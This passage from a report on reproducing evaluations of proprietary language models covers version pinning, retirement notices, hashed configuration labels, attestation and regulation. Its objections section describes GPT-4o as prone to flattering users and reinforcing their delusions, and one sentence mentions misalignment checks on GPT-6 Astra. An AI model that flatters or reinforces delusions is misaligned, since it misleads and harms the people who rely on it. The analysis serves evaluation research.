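Michaelov and colleagues argue that findings from evaluations that use proprietary models reliably apply only to the runs tested, and that reviewers may reject such a paper if its authors fail to justify their claims or limit them appropriately. Dong and colleagues want reviewers to use their checklist for reporting, not as grounds for rejection, partly because strict requirements could hurt researchers with little money.

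These positions can be reconciled. If a paper bases a broad claim on an undated alias, a reviewer can ask the authors to limit the claim to the dates of testing, which takes little work. Rejection makes sense if the paper's main conclusion depends on the broader claim. A study of a widely used service may be valuable even if nobody can repeat it, because the service affected its users at the time.

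### Adding an open-weight baseline

Evaluators can also run an open-weight model on the same task and report its results beside the proprietary model's. About half of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined made no such comparison. Four of the five studies they could run compared several models, and only one of those four was partly reproducible. However, five studies are too few to show whether comparisons help.

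A baseline lasts only if the evaluator keeps the weights and runs them independently. Using a commercial host of open-weight models does not reliably solve the problem of changing versions, although Michaelov and colleagues suggest that it does. Sarkar's host withdrew ten models within weeks, and the monitoring studies found that hosts also change the models they continue to serve. Michaelov and colleagues give sounder advice in recommending that researchers record where and when they downloaded the weights, and keep a copy that they can share if the licence allows.

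The record should also specify the software, the hardware and the precision of the weights, all of which can change the answers. For their own audit, Dong and colleagues read the papers with a downloaded copy of Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights, and reported its exact revision, the number format and the version of the software that ran it. This took about 90 hours of processing time on high-end GPUs. When they repeated the extraction with a different open-weight model, 96.7% of the results matched.

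Running the largest models is much harder. At two bytes per weight, Gemma 4 needs about 62 gigabytes of memory and fits on one of the 141-gigabyte GPUs the team used. The largest model in Sarkar's study has 675 billion weights and would need 1,350 gigabytes, or ten such GPUs, just to hold them. An evaluator with less equipment has to choose a smaller baseline, which may fail nearly every question on a difficult test and so provide little information.

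How much an open-weight baseline helps depends on the research question. If a study finds that a new prompting method raises scores by 5 points on both a proprietary model and an open-weight one, later researchers can still check the effect on the open-weight model. If a proprietary model serves only as the judge, an open-weight judge that agrees equally well with people can replace it.

Neither option helps answer questions about the proprietary model itself. Suppose a proprietary model scores 75% on a test of cyberattack skills, and an open-weight baseline scores 60%. If the baseline scores 60% again two years later, that is good evidence that the test still works as before, but it does not confirm that the proprietary model scored 75% or show what it would have done with a different prompt. Researchers would need access to the original model to test either.

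## What would providers have to disclose and keep fixed?

Only the provider of a proprietary model can offer that access, and often only the provider knows what changed while an evaluation was running. Michaelov and colleagues name three things that would reduce the problem: a way to request an exact version, continued access to earlier versions for a reasonable period, and some assurance that the provider is keeping both promises. They knew of no provider that offered all three.

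### What four providers promise

By late 2026, three of the four providers in this table let users request versions meant to stay fixed, but their promises differed. The table is based on documentation from September to December 2026, except Google's, which dates from May and July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names that can move | `chat-latest` and other aliases | Short names of models before Claude 4.6 | `latest` names, such as `gemini-flash-latest` | `deepseek-flash`, `deepseek-v4-pro` |
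| Names meant to stay fixed | Dated snapshots | Full model IDs | Names of stable models | None listed |
| What stays fixed | Recommends pinning for consistent output | Weights and configuration, but not router, safety classifiers or sampling logic | Stable models "usually don't change" | No stated promise |
| Minimum notice of retirement | 6 months; 3 for specialized models; 2 weeks or so for previews | 60 days | 2 weeks for previews | No stated minimum |
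| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Typically fail | May go to a newer model |
| Label for the serving configuration | `system_fingerprint`, deprecated | None in versioning guide | None in model guide | None in change log |

The format of a model's name does not show whether it refers to a fixed version. `claude-sonnet-4-6` and `deepseek-v4-pro` both consist of a model family and a number, with no date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, and its name has no date because Anthropic stopped including dates in snapshot names with the 4.6 generation. `deepseek-v4-pro` is an alias, as was `claude-sonnet-4-5` in Anthropic's previous generation.

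On 17 October 2026, DeepSeek moved another alias, `deepseek-flash`, to a new version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. The alias was five weeks old. By DeepSeek's figures, the score on ProgramBench rose from 20.3 to 29.1. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* has listed the dated version behind each name, but customers had to accept the new version or stop using the name. Tencent Cloud, which also hosts DeepSeek's models, planned to offer July's update of V4 Flash under a separate name, `deepseek-v4-flash-0731`, so that customers could decide when to switch. A provider can therefore give each version its own name even when the developer does not.

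Anthropic's promise has become narrower. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* stated that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and "do not change". The company now adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change, and says these updates are the most likely cause of unexpected behaviour from a stable model ID. The new wording is more accurate because its exceptions cover both the misrouted requests of 2025 and the classifier that later lowered Fable 5's programming score.

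Google replaces the model behind a `latest` name with every new release and warns users by email two weeks before. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives dates for four changes to `chat-latest` between June and November 2026 but does not identify the new snapshots. A reader who knows when an evaluation ran can tell whether it came before or after each change, but not which snapshot it tested.

Retirement notices do not always match the stated policy. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and gave that much for GPT-5. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4.1 and the last two snapshots of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January, three months later. Its policy allows three months' notice for specialized models and faster retirement for safety or legal reasons, but the announcement does not mention either exception.

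Anthropic shut down Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges that Ayyagari tested, on 30 November after 61 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. In 2025 it had given users of Claude Opus 3 just over six months' notice. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service set their own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there.

Providers' promises have become harder to check from outside. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not return log probabilities or let users set the temperature. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API. The two cheapest monitors no longer work on some of the most capable models, because log-probability tracking needs the API to return log probabilities and B3IT needs a temperature near zero. Evaluators of those models therefore depend more on what the provider discloses.

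### What to fix and what to label

A provider cannot reasonably freeze everything, because it has to repair faults, replace broken hardware and respond to new attacks. But it can keep the weights, number format, hidden system prompt and decoding method fixed for the life of a snapshot, since changing any one of them is effectively offering a different model. Labeling each change to the filters, inference software and hardware would be enough.

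OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` was meant to be such a label. In 2023, OpenAI told users that it would change when they altered their settings or when the company updated its infrastructure, which might happen a few times a year. Ristea and Mavroudis kept their settings constant and still saw dozens of values within months. Microsoft also warns customers that answers often vary even when the fingerprint and the random seed are the same.

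A better label would have two parts. The first would change whenever the provider altered something that could affect the answers, including a filter or the inference software. The second would identify the group of machines that handled the request. Evaluators could compare results that share the first part, and use the second to trace a fault that affects only some servers. xAI's *Fingerprint* describes a single label for the state of the whole backend, which covers the right components but would not separate changes that could affect the answers from differences in which machines were used.

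The label has to come from the server that generates the answer. In August 2025, some requests for Sonnet 4 reached the wrong servers. If the router had attached the labels, they would have identified the servers those requests were supposed to reach.

The label need not reveal any secrets. The provider can use a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that matches it. The provider would compute

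$$c=H(\text{configuration},\,r)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $r$ is a long random number that the provider keeps private. Without $r$, a rival could guess likely system prompts, hash each one and see whether any matched. If a dispute arises, the provider can show the configuration and $r$ to an auditor, who recomputes $c$. The provider cannot rewrite the record afterwards, although the hash alone does not prove that the servers used that configuration.

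This would satisfy at least some researchers. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked only for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model "whose behavior won't change out from under published results", and did not ask to see the hidden system prompt.

### Logs, warnings and overlap

Evaluators can see from a label that something changed, and a dated change log can show them what. OpenAI's log contains a good example. The company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. In the log, OpenAI named the models, described the affected tasks and recommended that users rerun their evaluations. Anyone who tested the models on images in those three days therefore knows that the scores are probably too low. The entry would have been more useful if it had included the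 time of the fix and an estimate of how much the bug had lowered scores. But OpenAI published it within days of the release, whereas Anthropic took more than a month to report the Sonnet 4 routing fault.

Advance notice of a model's shutdown gives evaluators time to finish a study, collect a judge's scores on anchors or choose a replacement. It works best when software can read it. OpenAI's API returns a `shutdown_date` for some models, which evaluation software could check before each run. In December 2025 DeepSeek put the expiry date of a temporary model, V3.2-Speciale, in the web address users sent requests to, so it would have been hard to miss.

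Once a model is gone, requests for it should fail. Anthropic returns an error, and Google Cloud typically does too. DeepSeek instead redirected requests for V4 Flash to V4.1-Flash to keep customers' programs working. That is convenient for a shop with a chatbot, but it can ruin an evaluation without anyone noticing. A provider could serve both kinds of customer by redirecting requests only for those who turn the option on.

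Notice helps with a bridge study only if the replacement is already available. Zhang and Yang's check of a new judge takes about 200 requests, which an evaluator could finish in a day, so a two-month overlap is ample for people who know about the change. It is too short for readers of a paper that spends six months in peer review, so they need access to the old model after its retirement.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees continued access to retired models. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement takes models away from researchers doing comparative studies. It has committed to keeping the weights for the long term and hopes to make old models public again, but it gives no date. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but they have to negotiate with its sales team. DeepSeek offers less stability through its endpoint but has published the weights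 of V4.1-Flash, so anyone who saved them can keep running the model. It has 552 billion parameters, however, so few academic groups could run it on their own machines.

Evaluators also need a flag on any answer that another model wrote or that the provider deliberately altered, as the hidden weakening of Fable 5 showed. The flag should appear in the API response, where a program can count it, not just in an app message. It should also distinguish altered answers from interrupted ones. OpenAI checks some work by GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. An evaluator who recorded such a stop as a wrong answer would underestimate the model's ability.

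### Proving which model answered

All these practices rely on the provider's honesty. Hardware attestation could reduce that reliance by having the chip vouch for the software it is running. The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes hashes of the software it loads. That software then hashes the weights.
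3. The evaluator sends a random number to the server.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, so the provider cannot reuse an old report.
5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published values for the snapshot.

The evaluator's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected part of the server. Otherwise the provider could alter the question before it reached the model, or have another model answer it.

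The protected mode can add little computing overhead. When Jianwei Zhu and colleagues benchmarked NVIDIA's H100 chips in 2024, it slowed typical language model requests by less than 7%, and large models by almost nothing. The engineering may be a greater burden. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, so it would need attested software for each, and it would have to publish new hashes after every update.

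A matching hash proves only that the software is the same as before. To learn what that software does, someone has to inspect it, and a provider may keep it secret. Attestation also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware, which is a weak assumption when the provider owns the data center. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access and less than \$1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from Intel's protected servers and then forge reports, including for NVIDIA's protected mode.

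Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust hardware. A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an output came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. However, the 2024 system zkLLM needed almost 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation that normally takes a fraction of a second. At that speed, a provider could prove a few disputed answers but not a whole benchmark.

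An auditor with access to the weights could instead rerun a random sample of requests and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences. This takes little computation but may miss rare interventions. Anthropic estimates that Fable 5's hidden safeguards alter 0.03% of answers. At that rate, an auditor would have to check about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. Sampling more heavily from sensitive topics would improve the odds.

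### Pledges and system specifications

Companies could make commitments before any of this technology is ready. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, which the research group Forethought wrote in response to the Fable 5 episode, proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter answers only under certain conditions. Employees who discovered a violation would then have clear grounds to report it.

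Forethought's concern goes well beyond evaluations. Hidden interventions are harder to detect than changes in training, because a company can introduce or withdraw them quickly and apply them to very few people. A company could use them to make an honest model less honest on a sensitive subject, or to target members of one political party. Governments that have pressed social networks to hide certain posts might press AI companies to hide certain answers.

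A pledge that bans undisclosed interventions might have allowed the Fable 5 safeguards, because Anthropic had disclosed them, though only in one paragraph of a system card that Goldman describes as 319 pages long. Forethought therefore wants the pledge to require prominent disclosure. Evaluators also need to know which answers were affected, so the pledge should require a flag on each affected answer.

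Forethought also proposes extending model specifications, in which companies describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's specification, Claude's Constitution, says Claude should help as well as it can or be open about where it falls short. The hidden safeguards plausibly conflicted with this, although they were in the software around the model. A company could apply the same standard to every deployment, or publish a separate system specification that covers the filters, routers and prompts as well as the model.

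A system specification could define which components belong in the configuration label. But it describes intended behaviour, and faults like those of 2025 would violate it unintentionally. Forethought acknowledges that voluntary pledges offer rather weak protection and expects outside verification to follow.

### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a version history. Companies that sign it must document each model, update the documentation for new versions and keep the earlier documents for ten years after the model's release. For the models that pose the greatest risks, they must also send the EU's AI Office an updated safety report when further training or new tools materially change what the model can do. If they make such a change deliberately, they must update the report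 first.

These rules would help a regulator reconstruct what happened, but would be less useful to outside evaluators. The code encourages companies to consider publishing their documentation but does not require it. It requires them to keep the documents but not to keep the model available.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A company could reasonably conclude that a new system prompt or a faster number format does not qualify, even if it changes benchmark scores by several points. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on safety frameworks and serious incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. An ordinary update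 would not count as an incident under either law.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, for people who run automated benchmark evaluations. Better records by evaluators are valuable, but evaluators cannot record a configuration that the provider has not disclosed.

These laws are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, so they barely address small changes. But regulators also rely on evaluations to judge catastrophic risk. If a model scores lower in March than in January on a test of its ability to help with cyberattacks, a regulator should want to know whether the model, its filters or only the inference software changed.

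### A model from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medicine. A program that looks for tumours in scans may improve with further training, but the FDA reviewed the evidence for an earlier version. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes generally need new approval.

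A provider of hosted models could adopt the same idea without a regulator. It would announce which changes it might make under an existing model name, how it would test them and how large a difference in results it would tolerate. Any other change would require a new name. For example, the provider might allow new inference software if accuracy on a large test changed by no more than half a percentage point.

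This check would require about 50,000 answers from each version to bring the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy down to half a percentage point, assuming accuracy near 80% and independent answers. A provider can do this much more easily than an outside evaluator, especially since it can run both versions on the same questions, which may reduce the number of answers needed.

The comparison does not hold for changes to the model itself. A device for reading scans has a stated medical purpose, so the manufacturer can test it on the relevant patients. People use a general language model for law, programming, poetry and much else, and a change may affect one of these uses without altering average accuracy. A plan of this kind would therefore suit changes to inference software and hardware, but new weights should always have a new name.

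### Objections

A model version that is kept fixed also keeps its flaws. VentureBeat's report on the end of API access to GPT-4o describes the argument that the model was unsafe because its training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. On this view, users' campaign to save the model was a sign of how strongly it had influenced them.

This is a good reason to stop offering a model to the public, but not to delete it or keep it from researchers, because people who study flattery need a model that flatters. The provider could restrict access to approved projects and run the old model behind current safety filters, with a label that shows which filters were active. If a model is dangerous enough to withdraw at once, the provider has to skip the notice and overlap periods, but it can still keep the log, the labels and the saved weights.

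Cost is a stronger objection to continuous access. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and an old model with few users still occupies a full set of chips. The largest model in Sarkar's study, for example, would need ten high-end GPUs. At an assumed \$3 per GPU-hour, one copy would cost about \$263,000 a year to keep running. Running it for only four announced weeks a year would cost about \$20,000. Storing the weights would cost roughly \$27 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte.

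These figures exclude the cost of the engineers who keep old software working on new machines, and the largest proprietary models may need far more memory. Still, based on these figures, a large company can probably afford to provide occasional research access, but may not be able to afford permanent service for every version. Labels, logs and flags add little to the cost of each request. Small hosting companies might reasonably offer only those, along with an error message when a model is no longer available.

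Disclosure can also help attackers, as Anthropic argued in defence of its hidden safeguards. A flag on every altered answer shows attackers which requests trigger the filter, and a detailed description of the filter would show them more. The description can stay private, because evaluators need only the flag to recognize an affected answer.

If flagging individual answers would reveal too much, the provider could report only how many answers in a large batch were altered. An evaluator who learned that 300 of 500 answers had been altered would know not to publish the score as a measure of the model's ability. An attacker would find it harder to work out which questions had triggered the filter, as long as the provider set a minimum batch size and watched for people who resubmitted nearly identical batches. But the evaluator could not remove the affected questions and rescore the rest, so individual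 flags are better where the risk is acceptable.

Rivals pose less of a problem. They might learn from a detailed log how a company makes its models cheaper to run, but they can learn from a hashed label only that something changed. The company can log a change as "new inference software" without explaining how the software works. If it considers even the timing of its updates sensitive, it could delay the public log entry by a few weeks, as long as the label changes immediately and evaluators can tell that their earlier results may no longer be comparable.
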